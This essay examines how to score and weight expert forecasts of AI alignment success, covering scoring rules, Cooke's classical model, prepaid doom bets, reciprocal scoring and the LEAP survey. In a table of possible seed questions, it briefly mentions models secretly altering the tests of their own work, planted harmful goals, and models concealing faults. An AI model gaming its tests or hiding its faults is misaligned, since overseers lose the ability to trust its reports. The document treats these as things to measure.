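Suppose that each event in a long series has a 25% chance of happening, independently of the others. Olga says 25% every time and Pavel says 5%. When an event happens, Olga's Brier score is better by 0.34 (0.5625 against 0.9025). When it doesn't, Pavel's is better by 0.06. Olga's average advantage per question is:

0.25 × 0.34 − 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.04

Olga's advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.40 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.173. Over n questions, her expected lead grows to 0.04n, while its standard deviation grows only to 0.173√n. The expected lead reaches two standard deviations when √n = 2 × 0.173/0.04 = 8.66, at n = 75. She would then be ahead about 97% or 98% of the time. After only ten questions, Pavel would be ahead 24% of the time, even though his probabilities are five times too low.

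The same reasoning gives a general formula. If one forecaster always gives the true probability q and another is always off by d, it takes about 16q(1 − q)/d² questions for their scores to differ by two standard deviations. Distinguishing a correct forecast of 25% from one of 15% takes 300 questions. Distinguishing a correct 5% from 1% takes 475, or about 300 with the logarithmic score, which makes better use of rare events. Many disagreements about AI catastrophe are of this size, but there are not hundreds of comparable catastrophes to check them against.

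Questions about AI usually provide less evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than the same number of unrelated questions would, because their answers are correlated. If progress is faster than expected, test scores rise, new systems come out earlier and more companies adopt them. A forecaster who expected fast progress would then be right about all of these for a single reason.

Suppose the organisers ask five questions on each of several topics, and answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.5. Each question carries a third as much information as an independent one, because 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so Olga and Pavel would need 225 questions. If every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.1, even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as ten independent ones, and the comparison could never reach two standard deviations.

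Useful differences between forecasters show up fairly quickly in tournaments. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, followed 216 volunteers in an IARPA-sponsored geopolitical tournament. Once 20 questions had resolved, the volunteers' past performance predicted their later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. Until 40 had resolved, however, the most useful part of that performance was how many forecasts people had made, probably because those who kept updating their forecasts were more accurate. Twenty questions are enough to find a tendency across 216 people, but too few to tell with confidence which of two experts is better.

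### How contests can spoil a proper rule

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their expected score. A prize for the best score can lead them to maximize their chance of winning instead. If ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 25% chance and nine of them say so, the tenth can report 20% and win outright if the event doesn't happen, which they all consider 75% likely. An honest report would have led to a ten-way tie. Reporting 20% worsens the tenth forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0025.

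Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five questions about quantities and prizes for the top three. One participant knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. This participant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less, because skill then mattered more than luck.

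Forecasters can also improve their average Brier score by skipping hard questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 would protect it by skipping every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because their expected score on such a question is worse than 0.16. An answer between 40% and 60% would worsen their average whatever happened. A forecaster with a record to protect would therefore avoid the most uncertain questions about alignment, where a government most needs advice.

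When a forecasting website adds up points instead of averaging them, as Metaculus did, people can climb the rankings by answering as many questions as possible. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median every time. Such a user would look skilled without contributing any information.

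The timing of forecasts can cause larger errors. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each person's Brier score over the time that a question stayed open. Suppose a minister has a 10% chance of resigning in the next two weeks and will otherwise certainly stay for the rest of the year. A forecaster says p for two weeks and then 0%. If the minister resigns, the question closes and those two weeks are the whole record. If not, they are only two weeks out of 52. The expected score is:

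0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The best value of p is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%, although the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. The organisers could make 10% the best report again by dividing by the planned length of the question, so that two weeks count as 2/52 of a year whatever happens.

Many questions about AI have the same structure. "Will an AI system cause a disaster before 2035?" can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the deadline. Even with a correct formula, the delay may tempt people to exaggerate the probability of yes. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who pointed out that a yes on one five-year question would soon earn many points, while a no would come so late that the forecaster would probably no longer care.

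This flaw also affects the evidence about superforecasters, because the IARPA tournament that made them famous used a similar rule. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it pointed out the problem at the time, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The error probably doesn't explain the superforecasters' success. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that exploiting the rule could have gained a team 10% to 20%, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the other research teams. The flaw may have had more influence on the popular practice of pushing a group's average forecast towards 0% or 100%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* concludes that this practice may owe some of its success to the faulty rule, though probably not much.

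Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. A tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize drew so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers made each participant publish at least three comments in later rounds. But comments help rivals, and one top-ten forecaster on Metaculus admitted to writing fewer for this reason. A Delphi panel depends on its members explaining their forecasts, so a prize for the most accurate panellist could harm it.

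Organisers can reduce these problems by asking everyone the same questions and requiring them to answer all of them. Instead of paying the winner, they can hold a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. But if the number of tickets barely depends on the score, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if it rises steeply near the top scores, they are again tempted to gamble. Organisers could also pay a group for the accuracy of its combined forecast, which gives its members a reason to help each other.

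### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by past accuracy is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the 1980s. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning.

Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which for a well-calibrated expert should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

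The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. For each range, let s be the share of true values that fell in it and r the share that should have. The organisers add up s × ln(s/r) over the four ranges and multiply the total by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. They then use the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the calibration score, so higher is better.

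An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's answer with an even spread over a range that extends slightly beyond the lowest and highest of all the experts' values and the true value. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 gets an information score of 0, because that answer treats every value as equally likely. An expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 gets 1.16.

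Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. In the example below, three invented experts have each answered ten seed questions, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| | Rosa | Sven | Tara |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4 | 4 | 2 |
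| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.0018 |
| Average information score | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.0045 |
| Weight | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Sven's calibration is worse than Rosa's, but his narrower ranges almost make up for it. Tara gave the most precise answers, but six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one. Tara would have received less than 1% of the weight even without a cut-off, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 real studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

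Organisers usually set the cut-off by trying different values, scoring the weighted panel on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value that gives the panel the highest score. This often leaves one or two people with nearly all the weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines a study of political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001 and the method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. That expert was the best of a poorly calibrated group, but their ranges still could not be trusted.

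Cooke objects to simply adding up Brier scores because someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. Murphy's method shows the difference by splitting the score into parts. The average score is 0.25 in both cases, but with 50 heads all of it comes from the base rate, and with 100 heads all of it comes from miscalibration. For yes-or-no questions, organisers could therefore keep the Brier score and look at its parts.

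### Whether the weights work on new questions

In the early evidence, Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the researchers had judged the results by the method's own formula, on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

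The true values of the quantities that experts are asked about seldom become known, so researchers test performance weights on seed questions they have set aside. The first attempts had mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke objects that leaving out questions biases the comparison against his method, because removing a question that an expert answered badly increases that expert's weight in the test on that question.

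Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

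The weighted panels scored higher overall because they were more informative. They gave narrower ranges but were modestly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on the new questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Which is better depends on the use. A company choosing between two designs may want the narrower range, while a regulator trying not to underestimate a disaster may prefer the wider one. The researchers also judged these tests by the product of calibration and information, and Cooke, who invented the method, helped write both papers.

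Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts really differ in skill. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members a thousand times. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which is strong evidence that some people are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty. However, this evidence comes from seed questions answered in one sitting, so it doesn't show that the same people would do best on a different kind of question.

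Individual experts' weights are much less certain than the method's average benefit. Cooke and colleagues examined a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, calculating the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100%. The choice of which three questions to leave out could therefore decide whose opinion became the panel's answer. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe consider ten seed questions too few to establish whether experts are calibrated, and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

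Related seed questions make this worse. The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. A worldwide surge in terrorism would make a well-calibrated expert wrong about every region at once. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depends on assumptions about how the questions are related. Across 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If the seed questions in every study were equivalent to only half as many independent ones, that share would fall to 53%.

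Calleo also simulated panels for which the true probabilities were known, and graded them with the pinball score. With the usual cut-off, Cooke's weights produced errors between 6% lower and 1% higher than equal weights did. Without a cut-off, the errors were 16% to 19% lower. Because the experts were simulated, the exact figures may not apply to real panels, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from giving poor forecasters less influence, and that relying on only the best one or two experts can lose that benefit.

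Forecasting tournaments support the same conclusion. Himmelstein and colleagues ranked 202 volunteers by their accuracy on early tournament questions, then used those rankings to weight their forecasts on 64 later ones. The crowd's Brier score improved from 0.271 with equal weights to between 0.238 and 0.251, depending on how they measured past accuracy. Weights based only on tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did about as well, at 0.239. Such tests could help a panel whose members have no track record, but the researchers had needed resolved questions to learn how much each test should count, and political knowledge has little obvious relevance to judging alignment.

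### Seed questions for alignment success

Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to start by describing an experiment that would settle the real question if anyone could run it. They can then look for smaller versions that somebody has already carried out but not published. For alignment, the ideal experiment would build systems far more capable than people, many times over, and count how often they did what their developers intended. AI companies and independent testers run smaller experiments on current systems, and their unpublished results could supply questions like these:

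| Possible seed question | What it would test | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 10,000 coding tasks did an unreleased model secretly alter the tests of its own work? | Knowledge of how current training goes wrong | Systems skilled enough to hide it |
| By how much did a new training method reduce deception on unfamiliar tasks? | Judgement of how far a remedy generalises | Remedies applied to far more capable systems |
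| How many of ten teams discovered a harmful goal that researchers had planted in a model? | Judgement of how well people can detect misalignment | Goals that nobody planted |
| How many days did a developer take to fix a serious safety fault? | Knowledge of how companies behave | Behaviour when a delay would cost them the lead |

The questions should come from several developers and cover different methods, since ten results from one model could all depend on the same quirk in its training. The organisers would also have to exclude experts who had already seen the results. This might rule out the people who know the systems best, unless companies supplied questions for one another's staff.

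Even good seed questions would differ somewhat from the question of whether alignment will succeed. The experts in the ice-sheet study faced a similar gap, because they were estimating sea-level rise as far ahead as 2300, as Lorenz and Fritz note. But the physical laws that govern ice are the same in every century, and measuring ice doesn't change its behavior. With AI, a researcher who assumes that models can't conceal their faults could predict the faults of today's models very accurately, but be badly wrong once models can conceal them.

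The form of the answer would also change, because Cooke's seed questions ask for ranges of quantities, while a probability of alignment success concerns one event that either happens or doesn't. Someone who knows how wide to make a range for test results may not be especially good at choosing between 20% and 60%. Yes-or-no seed questions would be closer to the alignment question, but each provides less information, so the panel would need dozens or hundreds of them, as Olga and Pavel did.

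Organisers could measure how quickly experts' forecasting skill declines as models differ more from the one they were shown. They might show experts one model's test results and ask them to predict those of its immediate successor, then of a model two generations later, and then of one that a different company trained by a new method. If the same experts did best each time, that would be a reason to give them more weight on alignment success. If the ranking no longer held after two generations, equal weights would be safer for systems that differ even more.

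## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked in time

Organisers can score answers to seed questions while the alignment question stays open. Forecasts of alignment success are harder to score because the outcome may be decades away, it happens only once, and in the worst case nobody is left to score it. Near-term events can act as signals, as in a conditional tree, but only if forecasters have correctly judged how those events are connected to the final outcome.

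### How little waiting teaches

A distant reward gives forecasters little reason to work hard. At a real interest rate of 3%, a $100 prize payable in 2100 is worth about $11 today, and most of today's experts won't live to collect it. Governments also have to make decisions about AI long before then.

Even someone who waited would learn little. Suppose Uma gives a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2100, and Viktor gives 25%. If people are still alive in 2101, an outcome to which Uma gave 95% and Viktor 75%, the odds in favour of Uma's forecast rise by a factor of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now favour Uma's by 56% to 44%. The odds would pass 10 to 1 only if ten independent civilisations in our position all survived.

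Surviving only part of the time to the deadline is even weaker evidence. If both forecasters spread their risk evenly over the years from 2027 to 2100, surviving until the end of 2030 multiplies the odds by only 1.013. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of five in Viktor's favour, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

### Why the best report can be 0%

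The lack of survivors also distorts what forecasters have reason to say. Let q be a forecaster's true probability of extinction and p the probability they report. Suppose the organisers pay a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. If they could pay it whatever happened, the expected reward would be:

(1 − q)(1 − p²) + q(1 − (1 − p)²)

This is highest at p = q, because the Brier score is proper. But nobody can pay or collect a reward after extinction, so the second term disappears:

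(1 − q)(1 − p²)

The forecaster's belief, q, now affects only the size of the expected reward. As long as q is below 100%, the best report is p = 0. Someone who believes the risk is 25% has an expected reward of 0.703 for reporting 25% and 0.75 for reporting 0%. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since its only remaining penalty, −ln(1 − p), is also smallest at p = 0. If failed alignment means extinction, the same forecaster does best by reporting a 100% chance of success.

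Reputation works in the same way. People can judge a forecast of human extinction only if they survive, so a forecaster who said 0% will look right to them and one who said 50% will look too pessimistic.

The problem doesn't require literal extinction. Suppose some people survive a catastrophe, but a reward is worth only a fraction v of its usual value to them. The best report is then:

p = qv / (1 − q + qv)

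If v is one tenth, someone who believes the risk is 25% does best by reporting about 3%. Forecasts of milder alignment failures, such as an AI agent breaking its developer's rules, don't have this problem because the winners can still enjoy their winnings.

### Bets paid in advance

An ordinary bet works when neither outcome would stop the losers from paying. Five people made such a bet in August 2026, on whether US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side expecting fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000. Taking that side is a good bet for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%.

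Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, so that the pessimist can spend the money before the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

If we ignore interest, these terms favour the pessimist when the chance of having to repay is below one half, so the probability they imply is 50%. But $100 in 2017 could have earned interest for 13 years. Let d be the probability that the world ends in the way the bet describes, r the real interest rate and T the number of years. The expected repayment, in the money of the day the bet began, is 200(1 − d)/(1 + r)ᵀ. It is below $100 when:

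d > 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ/2

At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet favors Yudkowsky if d is above 35% and Caplan if it is below. At 5.5%, the threshold falls to zero, because an ordinary investment would also have doubled the money. Caplan said he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The shorter period makes the pessimist's loan much more expensive, at a real interest rate of about 19% a year, so accepting the bet is better evidence of pessimism.

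| Real interest rate | Threshold for the 2017 bet (13 years) | Threshold for the 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

These thresholds reflect the bettors' beliefs only if expected money was all they cared about. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that his bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's talent for winning to keep the world going until 2030. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from any other loan, apart from putting two well-known people on record. Another reader pointed out that Caplan also had to trust Yudkowsky to repay him, and that someone who expected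 the world to end might not save the money to do so.

Pessimists may also want the money to fund efforts to prevent extinction, rather than to spend in their last few years. Colbourn made another prepaid bet, for €10,000, that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes him as giving a roughly 90% chance of doom if developers build artificial general intelligence, which he expected within five years. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year and paid the money to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Someone who thought such a group could save the world might accept poor odds to fund it.

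Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. That would be a strong objection to someone certain of doom, but it is weaker against someone who puts the risk at 30%, because they would still have to repay the debt in the other 70% of cases.

The 2017 bet also covers much less than alignment failure. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if they have permanently lost control to AI. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. One of Caplan's readers reported a 2008 bet that more directly tests whether misalignment leads to catastrophe. The reader had paid Yudkowsky $10 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a misaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to profit if he gave that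 combination less than a 1% chance.

A single bet shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. Organisers could get the probability itself by paying forecasters now as though the catastrophe had already happened, then settling the difference later if it doesn't. With a reward of $100 × (1 − Brier score), someone who reports a probability p of catastrophe gets $100 × (1 − (1 − p)²) immediately and another $100 × (1 − 2p) if people survive. The last column below shows the expected total for a forecaster who believes the risk is 25%.

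| Report | Paid now | Paid if people survive | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $75.00 |
| 5% | $9.75 | $90 | $77.25 |
| 25% | $43.75 | $50 | $81.25 |
| 50% | $75 | $0 | $75.00 |
| 75% | $93.75 | −$50 | $56.25 |

Forecasters again do best by reporting their true probabilities, though the organisers would have to add interest to the later payment and make sure that people who report more than 50% repay them. This might work for a deadline in 2030, but the organisers are unlikely to be alive to settle payments in 2100.

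### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach, intersubjective scoring, grades forecasters on how well they predict other people's judgements. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into groups that can't communicate, and asking each person to predict the median forecast of another group. The organisers can score everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for the event.

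Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers assumes that careful people who can't coordinate will naturally converge on the truth. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Once all three expect the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs, even if that answer is 0.

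Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one under four further assumptions: at least one person always works hard, the others know this, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone believes that hard work will lead the others to the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for alignment, because people who have studied the question for years still disagree widely.

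Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other group won't have seen, such as an important article in a rarely translated language. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams would not help with confidential test results at an AI company, which may be unavailable to all 50. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers have to keep the teams anonymous or compare each person with several groups.

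### Testing reciprocal scoring on questions with answers

To see whether the method makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They used data from 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices, temperatures and the number of earthquakes. For each quantity, participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecast.

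The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes based on the real outcomes, which the researchers call Brier scoring. Another competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery, whatever they forecast. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

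| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

On the middle forecast, which was the main measure, Brier and reciprocal scoring did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. On all five values together, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse (p = 0.03), improving forecasts about two thirds as much as Brier scoring did.

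But that second measure is a poor test because it adds up the squared distance between each of the five values and the truth, so someone can improve their expected score by giving the same number five times. An honest 5% value should usually be well below the truth, and the formula penalises it for that. The Brier group's typical range from lowest to highest value was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain part of its advantage. The pinball score would have avoided this problem.

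The main result is good evidence that people make a real effort when their reward depends on matching a respected panel. But the 17 superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the participants were predicting the forecasts of people who had a direct reason to be accurate. Neither group would have that reason with a question about alignment in 2100.

### Testing it on questions without answers

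A second study came closer to this situation. In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen successful forecasters. Over two weeks, they forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how those numbers would change if the government immediately introduced any of 11 policies, or either of two combinations of them. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's medians.

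The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for their effects on deaths in 2020. They expected the most effective option, a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. Later research on similar policies supported some of their rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but supported stay-at-home orders less strongly.

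The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, while the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September. The forecasters had a strong incentive to agree with one another, and both teams had access to published models and news stories. Their agreement on the policies therefore does not show that they estimated the effects correctly.

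After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by an average of 15%. This suggests that most treated the task as ordinary forecasting, perhaps because they were used to it. People who care less about accuracy might not treat it that way.

### When everyone shares an error

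Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which a forecaster wants both to be right and to win the prize. The best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and the median they expect from others:

report = (a × own estimate + b × expected median) / (a + b)

Here *a* measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and *b* measures how much they care about the prize. Under the model's assumption that everyone's information is centred on the truth, the two estimates agree.

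Suppose the experts' shared evidence is flawed and suggests a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only one forecaster has noticed that the right answer is 25%. If that forecaster cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best report is (25% + 9 × 5%)/10, or 7%. They hide most of what they know and still score worse than those who say 5%. If nobody notices the flaw, everyone says 5% and gets a perfect score.

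Forecasters may also converge on a well-known number without thinking about the question. AI Impacts has published a median of 5% in several surveys, and anyone asked to predict what AI researchers will say can look it up. The choice of group also affects the result, because forecasters predicting safety researchers' answers will usually give a higher probability of catastrophe than those predicting superforecasters' answers. The organisers of a large 2022 tournament on existential risk nevertheless used reciprocal scoring for questions they couldn't resolve in time.

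### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives a dissenter a reason to move towards the group. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can instead reward an unpopular answer. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and predict what share of the other respondents will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than respondents predicted.

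Suppose 100 experts say whether alignment is more likely to succeed than to fail. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 45% of the panel will say yes. Sixty say no, and each of them predicts that only 20% will say yes. The score has two parts:

answer score = ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predictions for it)

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

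The prediction score is zero if an expert predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise. For the 40 experts who said yes, it is 0.4 × ln(0.45/0.40) + 0.6 × ln(0.55/0.60), or −0.005.

| | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions for it | 27.7% | 68.9% |
| Answer score | 0.369 | −0.138 |
| Prediction score | −0.005 | −0.105 |
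| Total | 0.364 | −0.243 |

"Yes" wins although most experts said no, because it was more common than the panel had predicted.

Experts have an incentive to answer honestly because they reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who thinks success is more likely expects 45% of the panel to agree, but knows that the other side will predict a lower share. If that expert guesses the other side's predictions correctly, they expect the geometric mean of the panel's predictions for "yes" to be about 29%, so "yes" should be more common than predicted and "no" less common. An expert who thinks failure is more likely expects 80% to say no and the geometric mean for "no" to be about 74%, so "no" seems the better choice. Each side therefore expects to score best by answering honestly, although one side will score worse than it expected.

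This argument holds only for a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions about how common each opinion is. Specialists from different communities may not share those assumptions, especially if they mostly talk to people who agree with them. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Frank and colleagues in 2017, in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

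Honest answers can still be wrong, so a related method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. This works well when an informed minority knows about a common mistake. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, so "Harrisburg" is more popular than predicted. But if 40 alignment researchers share a mistaken theory and everyone else underestimates how widespread it is, the method favours the mistake.

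| Method | What organisers can verify | What they cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Bet paid in advance | Which terms someone accepted, and whether they repaid | Whether they accepted because of their beliefs |
| Reciprocal scoring | How close a forecast is to another group's median | Whether that median is accurate |
| Bayesian truth serum | Whether an answer was more common than people predicted | Whether any particular person was honest, or the answer correct |

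### How a forecast about a panel became a forecast about AI

Organisers can also ask experts to forecast what a panel will conclude once its members have seen what happened. This lets organisers score forecasts on questions that have no objective measure. But readers can easily mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for a forecast of what will happen, and the researchers behind LEAP, the panel of AI experts, have done so.

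LEAP's first survey, in 2025, included the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. Panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results on 10 November 2025, it reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The full report's main text did the same, but a footnote described a third quantity, the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". Readers on an online forum noticed the problem within days.

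One critic used an example to show how much the wording could matter. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will mostly choose "rapid". If it isn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of mostly choosing it. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The expert has reasoned correctly, but their answer about the panel is much higher than their probability of rapid progress. If the panel had the same 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer would be 28%.

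The actual question was about a share of the votes, and the best answer also depends on the scoring formula. Suppose the expert expects 90% of panellists to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The mean of these two shares, weighted by the expert's probabilities, is again 36%, which is the best answer if the organisers score the squared error, as LEAP did. If they scored the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

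Working backwards with those same vote shares, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had about a 4% chance. An expert who gave the same answer but expected the panel to be unanimous and correct would believe the chance was 23%. We can't tell from the published average which is closer to what the experts thought, and some of them probably misread the question, as one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing.

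The institute accepted the criticism. It changed the report to describe 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to choose "rapid", and updated its announcement by 25 November. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, had also agreed that it should have described the scenarios as the best match among three options, so that progress even slower than the slow scenario would still count as slow. These corrections fixed the description, but readers still couldn't tell from them which question each respondent had answered.

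The researchers defended asking about the panel's vote. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario has occurred, so a direct probability of rapid progress might be impossible to score. A vote gives a definite result, so the institute can reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than a single member. A stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened, but could still usefully forecast what the others would say. Karger added that the disputed question was only one part of a long report and had little effect on its main findings.

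The first two points are good reasons to include a question that organisers can score, but not to omit the direct one. The critic suggested asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, their probability that each scenario would win the vote, and their estimate of the share of panellists who would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Organisers could score the vote forecasts in 2030 and use the other answers to learn what the experts believed.

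Even after the correction, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the claim of a 23% chance in a December blog post that also used the corrected wording. Similar descriptions have appeared since, including in the introduction to Karger and colleagues' paper on the survey of economists that gave rapid progress an average of 14%. The introduction describes the answers as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario, but the survey asked for the probability that a panel would most often choose that scenario. Respondents were told to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the panel's experts, which makes the task clearer than LEAP's. The survey had begun in October 2025, before the criticism of LEAP.

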